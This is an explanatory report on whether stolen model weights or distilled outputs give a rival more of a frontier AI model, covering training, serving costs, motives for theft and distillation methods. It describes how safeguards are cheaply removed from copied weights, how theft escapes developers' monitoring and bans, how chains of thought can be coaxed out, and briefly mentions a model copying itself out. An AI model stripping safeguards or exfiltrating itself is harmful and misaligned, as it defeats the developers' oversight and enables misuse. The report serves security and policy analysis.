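# Whether model weights or distilled outputs matter more to a rival copying frontier AI

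## Two ways to copy an AI model, and the claim about which matters more

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models and mostly sell access to them without giving customers the models themselves. A rival can copy a frontier model in two ways. It can steal the weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the trained model, or it can use distillation, which means questioning the model as a customer would and training a model of its own on the answers.

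Many specialists think protecting a model's weights matters more than protecting its outputs. One argument is that a rival who stole the weights of a sufficiently capable model could run it privately as a researcher to help develop the model's successors. A collection of saved answers would give the rival much less of that ability, or none.

### What weights are and how training sets them

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation passes through many layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds another set of numbers called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture,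 before training sets the weights and biases. Most people call both "weights", and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND of how AI companies could keep attackers from copying model weights, does the same.

A model's weights are stored as a file. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file for a leading model is likely several terabytes. Two trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, would take up four terabytes. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

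Training changes the numbers in that file in small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the target, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. When the task is to predict the next token, the usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1.

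The same procedure runs on different material at different stages. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the sequence. In pre-training, the model picks up broad knowledge by predicting the next token across enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems, each attempt is checked for success, and the weights are adjusted to make successful approaches more likely.

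All of these stages change the same set of numbers, so the finished file contains the results of all of them. This matters more now because recent improvements come increasingly from work done after pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But some of that improvement comes from letting a model use more computing power while it answers, and a thief would have to supply that power.

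### What a customer sees, and the two routes

Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their prompts to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Some developers choose to return more, such as token probabilities or the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) treats returning these richer outputs as potentially forfeiting intellectual property, since they give a competitor more to train on. CNAS notes that many American developers hide the chain of thought for that reason, although users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Someone distilling through an API therefore works mainly from finished text, and *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, assumes no access to the raw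 scores behind the model's choice of words.

Suppose a company sells a model that repairs faulty software, and an intruder working for a rival breaks into the company's network and copies the four-terabyte file of model weights. The rival loads the file onto its own chips, using software that fits the model's architecture. The copy makes the same repairs and the same mistakes as the original. The rival can run as many copies as its chips allow, train the model further, or train away its refusals, and the company can't monitor what it does.

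Suppose instead that the intruder fails. The rival opens customer accounts, submits 100,000 faulty programs and saves the repair that the company's model returns for each. It then fine-tunes a model it already has to imitate those repairs when given the faulty programs. The company's model is called the teacher and the rival's model the student. The student becomes better at repairing programs like those in the collection, but how much it improves at anything else has to be tested. Its weights differ from the teacher's, which the rival has never seen, and its architecture may differ too.

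Distillation itself is legitimate. Google researchers developed a form of it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Toner says Google still uses distillation to make its lighter Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Adversarial distillation relies on access to the teacher model that its owner has not authorised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also raises a safety concern in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which is that the student can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safety measures. CNAS uses the term more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

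### The claim in three steps

Put as an argument, the claim that weights matter more runs as follows.

1. Distillation yields a weaker and later copy of the teacher.
2. The weights yield the model itself.
3. A model that is good enough at AI research helps its holder train the next model.

A rival with the weights would then start developing the next model from the same position as the leader, while a rival with distilled answers would start from behind. The argument depends on all three steps, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

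A distilled copy almost inevitably comes later, because a rival can query only a model that is served to outsiders, and must then collect the answers and train on them. The rival cannot query an internal model, one that its developer uses but has not released. Whether the copy must also be weaker is less clear, because the rival adds training of its own.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but cannot make them equal. He was responding to a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei has a commercial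 stake and gives no measurement to support his estimate.

Other estimates of the gap are similar. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier, and The Decoder reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that open-weight models trail by a few months in cybersecurity. But these figures measure the whole gap between open and closed models, whatever its causes. CNAS points out that isolating distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

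So informed people disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies keep up. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they do. But NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes these campaigns as the core of the companies' development strategy.

The step from weights to the model itself looks the safest. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, known as inference compute. In 2024, RAND estimated that running the models of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies all day would need a great many chips, and could do little with the model without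 them.

How much a stolen model would speed up a thief's research depends on which model it is. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that theft is most worthwhile when the model is unreleased and speeds up research. For example, if a future internal model made OpenAI's own AI research five times faster, Banerjee reasons that a thief who ran it would gain the same speed-up. This assumes that the model would help as much in an organisation with different staff and fewer chips. Without such a speed-up, the model may not be worth much to steal. Banerjee adds that buyers have little reason to pay for stolen models if published ones are only a couple of months behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar distinction in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, while the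 theft of a system with human-level general abilities would matter enormously. On this reasoning, the claim could become true within a year even if it is false of the models available now.

CNAS argues that American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, but that distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require the weights. This argument is about how exposed each asset is, so it doesn't refute the three steps. It does affect what a company should protect first, because the less valuable asset can do more damage if rivals can take it every day and can hardly ever take the more valuable one.

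### Three meanings of "replicate"

Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by copying a model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* defines distillation as a process in which a student model replicates its teacher's capabilities. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. Both can be right, because copying can mean replicating a model's benchmark scores, the model itself, or its owner's ability to build the next one.

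Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew the distinction between scores and sameness precisely in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Their definitions were written for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, but they also apply here. T(x) is the teacher's output on an input x, and S(x) is the student's.

- Task accuracy is the probability that S(x) is the correct answer.
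- Fidelity is the probability that S(x) = T(x), whether or not the answer is correct.
- Functional equivalence means that S(x) = T(x) for every possible x.

Matching benchmark scores requires only task accuracy, the easiest of these goals, and a student can achieve it without closely resembling its teacher. Two models that each get 80 questions right on a test of 100 may share as few as 60 of those right answers. Jagielski and colleagues observe that accuracy and fidelity conflict when the teacher is wrong, since a faithful copy should repeat errors that an accurate one should avoid. A benchmark also covers only the questions its makers chose to include.

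Having the same model is a much stronger condition. A stolen weights file meets it immediately, even for abilities nobody has tested. Outputs are enough only in simple cases. If a model is the straight line y = ax + b, two questions are enough to find a and b. Jagielski and colleagues did something comparable for a two-layer neural network, using very high-precision outputs. They also proved that some two-layer networks, 3k units wide, take on the order of p^k questions to copy exactly, where p is the number of values each input can take. With p = 256, as in an ordinary digital image, and k = 10, a network only 30 units wide would take about 10^24 questions, too many to be practical. The proof concerns networks constructed to be hard to copy, so it doesn't establish a minimum for real language models. Still, successes against commercial language models have been partial. *DistillGuard* cites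 work from 2024 that extracted projection layers, one component of the model, through an API.

Even perfect knowledge of a network's behaviour would not be enough to work out its exact weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In a common kind of network, for example, doubling all the numbers that feed into one unit and halving the numbers that lead out of it does not change how the network behaves. This would not matter to a rival who only wanted to use the model.

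Neither route directly gives a rival the ability to build the next model. That takes chips, data, skilled people and the training recipe, meaning the code, data choices and methods that produced the original model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the methods as a separate asset. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Banerjee thinks stolen weights show a thief the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that weights can also reveal some of the methods.

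A thief who has only the weights file may therefore own a model that it could not have made and does not know how to improve. In the research step of the claim, the stolen model is supposed to close that gap by working out the missing methods itself. Distillation can help too. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that a student model that has learned to program from its teacher can generate training data, write training software and automate the testing of new models. They concede that how much ability distillation transfers is unclear and disputed. If they are right about programming, both theft and distillation give a rival some help with its next model, and the case for the weights depends on how much better the original is at research than its student.

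## What a thief can do with a copied set of weights

Open-weight models offer the best evidence of what a thief could do with copied weights, because anyone who downloads one holds the same kind of file that a thief would copy. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In one respect, the comparison overstates what a thief could do, because Moonshot published documentation with the file and helped other people run it, and the victim of a theft would do neither.

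### What the holder gets

A copy behaves exactly like the original, apart from small rounding differences between chips, and has abilities that customers can't fully use. Developers put part of their protection in separate software that screens prompts and answers, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also switched this software off when they compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, because they wanted to measure the most that each model could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for K3.

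Paying customers run into these safeguards on ordinary benchmarks. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes an in-house set of 80 programming tasks, some about security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a fallback on 13 more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.

Unlike a customer, a thief who has the weights doesn't need the developer's continuing consent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, automated filters and bans all require control over access to the model. The developer can't ban someone who runs the weights on private chips, and it can't alter or retire the copy. A copy would also let a rival AI company keep its research private, because prompts sent to a competitor's API would show the competitor what it was working on.

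An API also hides most of the numbers that a model produces. K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, and it computes a probability for each one at every step. For a 1,000-token answer, a customer sees only the text, while someone with the weights can record about 164 million probabilities and read any chain of thought that the developer hides from users. A thief can therefore also distil the stolen model, using much more information than a customer gets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, predicts that Chinese developers will do this with any American model they steal, because a smaller distilled model would need fewer chips.

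Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model turns a prompt into probabilities. K3 has 93 layers with 7,168 of these numbers per token at each, or more than 660,000 per token in all. Researchers study activations to find out how a model reaches its answers, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. A rival would probably use activations mostly to work out why the copy fails at something before training it further.

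A thief can start training the model further at once. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post from LMSYS, a group that develops free software for running and training models, describes a 12-hour run of reinforcement learning on Moonshot's public K3 weights. The model's score on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is oddly low for a model that gets 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the run probably limited how long the model could think. The result is therefore better evidence that outsiders could train the weights straight away than that they improved on Moonshot's work.

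A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. *Kimi K2.5*, a summary of an independent safety evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, reports that one tester cut the model's refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities, using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Removing safeguards has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200. The public model library Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term for versions with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

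Removing a model's protections does not strictly require its weights. *MAIAM* also cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold, though it adds that the job is far cheaper with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says anyone with the weights can trivially disable an add-on guard model, a second model that checks the first. It describes encrypting the parameters so that the model runs only after authorised decryption as more promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on a frontier model.

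### What the file leaves out

Many people can run K3, but they can't learn how to rebuild it from the published files. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the amount of training text and Moonshot's collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that Moonshot also held back parts of the training process. Voss, a blogger, includes among the missing information the developer's evaluations, which record where the model failed.

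A rival that wants to build the next model would badly need information that the weights don't show, such as which data mixtures the developer tried and which training runs it abandoned. Banerjee mentions a possible exception: if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief could ask the model about the developer's methods. A commenter on the post doubts that frontier models have been trained on such documents.

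The weights also come without the software that serves the model efficiently. When LMSYS first got K3 running, it produced about 44 tokens a second for a single request. Fifteen rounds of optimisation raised this to about 113. LMSYS then added a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 can check the guesses in one pass. This raised the speed to about 423, more than nine times the original speed with the same weights. LMSYS had to train the draft model specially for K3, and engineers from Moonshot and NVIDIA helped with the rest, which is help a thief would not get. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also released some of its attention code, a communication library and tools for running agents, but these were separate from the weights.

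How much software a thief would have to write to run a stolen model depends on how unusual the model is. LMSYS says the earlier Kimi K2.5 closely resembled models that its software already served, so most of the software worked. K3 differed from conventional models in several ways, and LMSYS had to rebuild much of its software.

The tools around a model look easier to replace. The main one is the harness, the program that lets a model run commands, edit files and keep track of a long task. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another one. But Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that the quality of K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness doesn't feed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A thief who didn't know this might think the copy was defective.

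### Weights with no instructions

K3's users at least know its architecture. An online forum exchange, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considers a harder case, in which a thief has only the weights of an unreleased model and there is no public information about it.

According to one reply, the file would at least list every table of weights with its size, and probably a descriptive name. A thief could then try the standard activation functions (the fixed non-linear functions inside the layers) one by one and see which gave the best results. According to a second reply, the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contains, and most of that time would go to reinventing algorithms. The second reply gives the example of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models,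 which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but K3 shows where the difficulty would lie. From the sizes of its tables, a thief could see that K3 has 93 layers, that nearly every layer contains 896 alternative blocks called experts, and that 7,168 numbers pass between layers. The thief couldn't tell from the sizes that K3 uses only 16 of those experts for each token, because that number doesn't change the size of any table. The sizes also wouldn't reveal the formula for K3's nonstandard activation function or the two constants in it. Moonshot supplies these settings in a small configuration file alongside the weights.

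Wrong guesses can also be hard to notice. At one stage, LMSYS's software recomputed a value inside K3 with a slightly different formula. Every output still looked correct, but the model's running memory of the text drifted from what it should have been.

The person who gave the wide range also called the scenario unrealistic, and so did the person who wrote the final reply. Anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code, and working out the architecture would then not be too hard. The questioner concluded that "stealing the weights" is shorthand for stealing the weights and the other necessary pieces. That seems right for an intruder inside a company's network, since the company's servers need both the weights and the code to run the model. So people who compare theft with distillation usually mean theft of the weights and some of the code.

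### How big a copy is, and what it takes to run one

The size of a weights file in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers can store each parameter with fewer bits, but this loses some precision. The table shows the file size for K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and the smallest number of chips whose combined memory would hold one copy. The chips are NVIDIA's H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, and its H200, with 141.

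| Bits per parameter | File size | H100s to hold it | H200s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 10 |

Moonshot published K3 in a 4-bit format. The weights would take up 1.4 terabytes if every parameter used exactly 4 bits, but the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model for *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) and found that the download is 1,560.94 gigabytes. Each block of 32 parameters shares an extra scaling number, which raises the average to about 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Most of the rest comes from parts that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it.

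Real deployments need more chips than the table suggests, because the software has to divide the model evenly. K3's dimensions allow it to split each layer across 16 or 32 chips, but no number in between. Sixteen H100s are too few, so Hyperstack used 32, spread over four servers. Renting them cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Newer chips reduce the number needed. *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe from the makers of vLLM, another serving program, gives a setup with two servers of H200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently that way.

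To run K3, a holder of the weights needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters, even though the chips use only a small part of the model for each token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer that has experts, a component called the router sends each token to 16 of the 896 experts. The next token may need a different 16, and nobody can tell in advance which, so all 896 have to be loaded.

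The computing needed per token depends on the number of active parameters, and K3 has 104 billion. Each active parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 208 billion operations. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, each would take about 5.6 trillion operations, or 27 times as many. A thief thus faces a high fixed cost for loading the model and a fairly low cost for each token after that. One copy can also serve many requests at once, which spreads the fixed cost.

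Every request needs working memory for its own text, which limits how many requests a copy of the model can handle at once. Hyperstack's setup accepted up to 49 requests at a time but had room for only about 140,000 tokens among them, and one long research task could use up most of that. Hyperstack had spare memory it could have used to make more room. LMSYS also describes splitting the working memory among eight chips instead of keeping a full copy on each, which raises its capacity about 7.9 times. So a company or government could easily afford one copy of a model like K3, but running thousands of long tasks in parallel would take a large stock of chips and good software.

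### Why anyone would steal them

Banerjee rejects the most obvious motive, selling access to the stolen model, because a state such as Russia has too few chips and too small a customer base to match the original developer's prices. Moonshot's experience supports this. Leung (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that demand surged within 48 hours and that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity. It was charging roughly half as much as some American competitors, so it had no trouble finding customers. A thief with fewer chips would reach the same limit sooner.

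Selling public access to the stolen model would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that developers could train a model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service they suspected. Banerjee thinks selling access might be profitable only if nobody else offers the stolen model, and even then the victim could release its own best model and undercut the thief.

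Misuse is a stronger motive because the safeguards are easy to remove, though someone who wants a compliant model can already download one. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by AISI and CAISI. A thief would gain the stolen model's advantage in ability over downloadable ones, which in July 2026 was large for at least one dangerous skill. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the flaws on average, compared with none for K3.

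The third motive is resale to another state. Banerjee thinks a sale might bring in $100 million or more, though less if open-weight models are close behind. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At $100 million, even a seven-month lead would cost the buyer about $14 million per month, and the lead would shrink during negotiations. However, AISI's figures cover only cyber ability and come from models released before K3. A buyer might pay more for an ability that open-weight developers were slower to match.

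The remaining use for stolen weights is to run a model before its developer releases it, which Banerjee considers worth the effort if the model speeds up AI research. Moonshot, for example, says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. A thief who had copied that version could have used it before K3 was released. Banerjee lists two other possibilities, activists who publish a model on principle and a model that copies itself out, but neither involves a rival trying to catch up.

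### Why an unreleased model may be worth more

A model is worth less to a thief once it goes on sale, because a rival can then pay to use it or distil it. Until then, theft is the only way to get its abilities. The Cipher Brief argues that internal models are the more valuable target because they are the most advanced and some are specialised for AI research. The advantage lasts only until the developer releases the model or somebody else builds one as good, and how much the thief gains depends on what they accomplish with it in the meantime.

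A thief might also want an early version of a model that has not yet been trained to refuse requests, because the thief would not have to remove safeguards and risk damaging the model. At present this saves little, since removing the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 took about ten hours and less than $500. The advantage would be much greater if developers found a way to make safeguards hard to remove, because a thief could then easily use only the versions from before that step.

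A version saved before post-training has no refusal training, but it also lacks the reinforcement learning that makes a model good at long, difficult tasks. The thief would have to do that training without the developer's recipe. A rival that wants a capable researcher right away would do best to steal a fully trained internal model without refusals, if the developer keeps one for its own staff or for testing.

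## How distillation turns another model's outputs into training data

A rival that can't get a model's weights has to work from what the model writes. The rival in the earlier example, which sends 100,000 faulty programs to another company's software-repair model, would go through much the same cycle of steps to copy any other skill.

### From prompts to a trained student

The rival starts by choosing prompts. CNAS notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often. A broken program that the student can already fix will teach it little, and one that the teacher can't fix will get a wrong answer, so the most useful prompts are between these in difficulty. The rival doesn't have to write every prompt itself. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) took their prompts from a public collection of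 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic.

Next, the rival sends the prompts and saves the answers. This is cheap for short questions. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at $173.28, or less than two cents each.

The rival then filters the teacher's repairs. It can run each program's tests and discard the repairs that fail. If the teacher repairs 80% of 100,000 programs correctly and the tests catch every bad repair, the rival keeps 80,000 correct repairs, so its training set is more accurate than the teacher.

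The rival fine-tunes its student on the remaining pairs of faulty and repaired programs, then tests it on programs held back from training. The rival can use the programs the student still gets wrong to choose prompts for the next round. It also has to test unrelated skills, because Wildeford and Bearman warn that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training, and that the student doesn't always improve. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's final ability depends partly on how many outputs the rival obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

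### Two ways to measure the student's error

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress large models into small ones. They noticed that a large model's probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. They therefore trained the small model, called the student, to match all of the probabilities produced by the large model, called the teacher.

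A language model makes a prediction like this for every token it writes. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to machine translation by adding up the losses over the whole text:

L_match = − Σ_j Σ_k q(k | x, y_<j) × ln p(k | x, y_<j)

- x is the prompt, and y is the text that follows it.
- j is a position in that text, and y_<j stands for all the tokens before that position.
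- k runs through every token in the vocabulary.
- q is the probability that the teacher gives to k as the next token, and p is the probability that the student gives to it.

Training changes the student's weights to reduce L_match and leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. The loss is lowest when p equals q for every token at every position.

A customer who gets only text doesn't know q, so the customer has to use a simpler loss:

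L_text = − Σ_j ln p(y_j | x, y_<j)

Here y_j is the token the teacher wrote at position j. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss of pre-training, applied to the teacher's answers instead of internet text. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard way to distil models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

A four-word vocabulary is enough to show what the simpler loss leaves out. Suppose the prompt is "This soup needs more", and the teacher and two students assign these probabilities to the next word.

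| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pepper | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| water | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Student A matches the teacher exactly, while Student B treats gravel as a likely ingredient. L_match is 0.93 for A, the lowest value possible here, and 1.49 for B, so training would correct B. But if the rival has only one sampled answer, "salt", L_text is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, for both students. The sample doesn't show that pepper would also have been a good answer and gravel a bad one. Training on it would even pull A away from the teacher, since the loss would fall to 0 if A gave salt a probability of 1.

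If the teacher picks its words at random according to its own probabilities, then L_text, averaged over enough answers, leads the student to the same target as L_match. The rarer a word is, the more samples this takes. The teacher would write "gravel" about once in 100 answers, and there is a 37% chance that 100 answers would not include it. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. It would take about a billion sampled answers to see the 7 once.

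Hinton and colleagues also found a way to make small probabilities count for more. A model first computes a raw score z for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities for the soup become 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06, so gravel has nearly six times as much influence on the loss. In one experiment with a high temperature, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any 3s in training. It learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The student's own scores for "3" were too low, but after the researchers raised them by an amount tuned on the test itself, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

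Kim and Rush's results suggest that a rival can distill a model effectively from its text alone. Their students learned from a single translation of each sentence, the one that the teacher's search ranked highest. In German–English translation, that output accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, this training beat word-by-word matching of probabilities from English to German, and did about as well from Thai to English. A student can learn much of what a single answer leaves out from the variety of similar sentences it sees. A rival can also use text even if its student splits words into different tokens from the teacher's. Matching probabilities is difficult in that case, even with stolen weights.

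### Four uses for a teacher's outputs

A rival can do more with a stronger model's outputs than imitate its answers. CNAS describes four uses, which come at different points in training.

The first is synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. Developers want more good text than the internet can supply, and other companies don't share their datasets. Developers therefore already prompt their models to invent scenarios and tasks for training the next generation. A rival can prompt a stronger teacher instead of its own model. In the software example, the teacher could write the faulty programs as well as the repairs. The rival can use this data in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

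A rival can also collect the teacher's chains of thought, where it can get them, and train on those, again at either stage.

In data cleaning, the teacher marks duplicates, junk and subtle mistakes for removal from data the rival already has. Suppose a rival has a million worked solutions, of which 10% are wrong, and the teacher catches 80% of the wrong ones while mistakenly rejecting 5% of the right ones. That leaves 855,000 right solutions and 20,000 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. The student improves without training on any text the teacher wrote, which would also make the teacher's influence hard to detect in the student.

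The last use is grading during reinforcement learning. The student attempts a problem, the teacher grades the attempt, and the grade becomes the reward. CNAS points out that any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether someone has converted a large program into another language with every feature intact. Rivals therefore have most reason to use the teacher as a grader for long, complicated tasks that no automatic test covers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's report that one campaign used Claude this way.

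These uses reinforce one another. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a student model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it first imitates good solutions, it will solve more problems and have more successes to learn from during reinforcement learning.

### Why grading is different

The common argument that a copy can't be better than the original is strongest for imitation, because L_match is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, mistakes included. The argument is a little weaker with filtering, since the rival can throw away some of the mistakes, and much weaker with grading. In grading, the student writes its own attempts, and a correct solution earns the reward even if the teacher would never have found it. The limit is then what the teacher can recognise as good work, and people and models can often recognise a solution that they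 couldn't have produced. For example, checking that two numbers multiply to give a third is far easier than finding the two numbers from their product.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training method that needs only text from the teacher, described in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student makes eight attempts. The teacher compares the two sets and writes a list of weighted criteria that target what the student's attempts lack. It then checks each attempt against each criterion, without being told which model wrote it. The reward for an attempt is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

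One problem asks for a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd and 2024 is even. The grading criteria had weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, a total of 22. One attempt factorised the expression correctly and argued coherently, but didn't give the general proof about odd and even numbers. It missed one criterion worth 5 and scored 17/22, or 0.77. Another attempt made up a derivation and guessed 337. It earned only the 5 points for stating a final answer and scored 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each attempt a single overall mark, the marks were 0.70 and 0.55, so the made-up derivation scored much closer to the coherent attempt.

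Training then makes the student more likely to write attempts like those that scored above the others in their group. If all eight attempts meet a criterion, or all eight fail it, that criterion has no effect on what the student learns.

Hong and colleagues also compared how well this reward and the teacher's own probabilities identified correct attempts. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at random, the criteria ranked the correct one higher 90% of the time. The teacher's probability of writing each attempt did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A teacher can evidently assign a low probability to a correct solution because its style is unfamiliar, yet still grade it as correct. This is good evidence that grading passes on something that imitation does not. In training, the graded student closed 74% of the gap to its teacher in competition mathematics, compared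 with 42% for a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts.

The student was still worse than its teacher, though. The experiment shows that grading is an efficient way to learn from a teacher, but not whether a student can surpass one. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports a student that surpassed all its teachers in tests of mathematics and programming. Each teacher was a specialist of the same size as the student. The method makes the student differ from a reference model in the same direction as the teachers do, but pushes it further. Because this requires the teachers' probabilities, a thief with the weights could use the method, but a customer who sees only text could not.

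Some methods let the student learn from its own attempts but are still imitation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student when this model scores its answers as the teacher's. A student trained this way does best by becoming indistinguishable from its teacher, so the argument that a copy can't be better than the original still applies.

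Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a student trained on a teacher's grades could absorb the teacher's errors as if they were rules. Their experiments used small students, mostly on mathematics, and they leave tasks that are harder to check for future work. A rival would also need access to the teacher throughout training, because the student's attempts keep changing, whereas it can collect ordinary answers once and save them. Wildeford and Bearman describe a compromise in which the rival has the teacher produce ranked responses in advance, then uses the rankings in reinforcement learning. The rankings would become less useful as the student stopped making the kinds of mistakes they cover.

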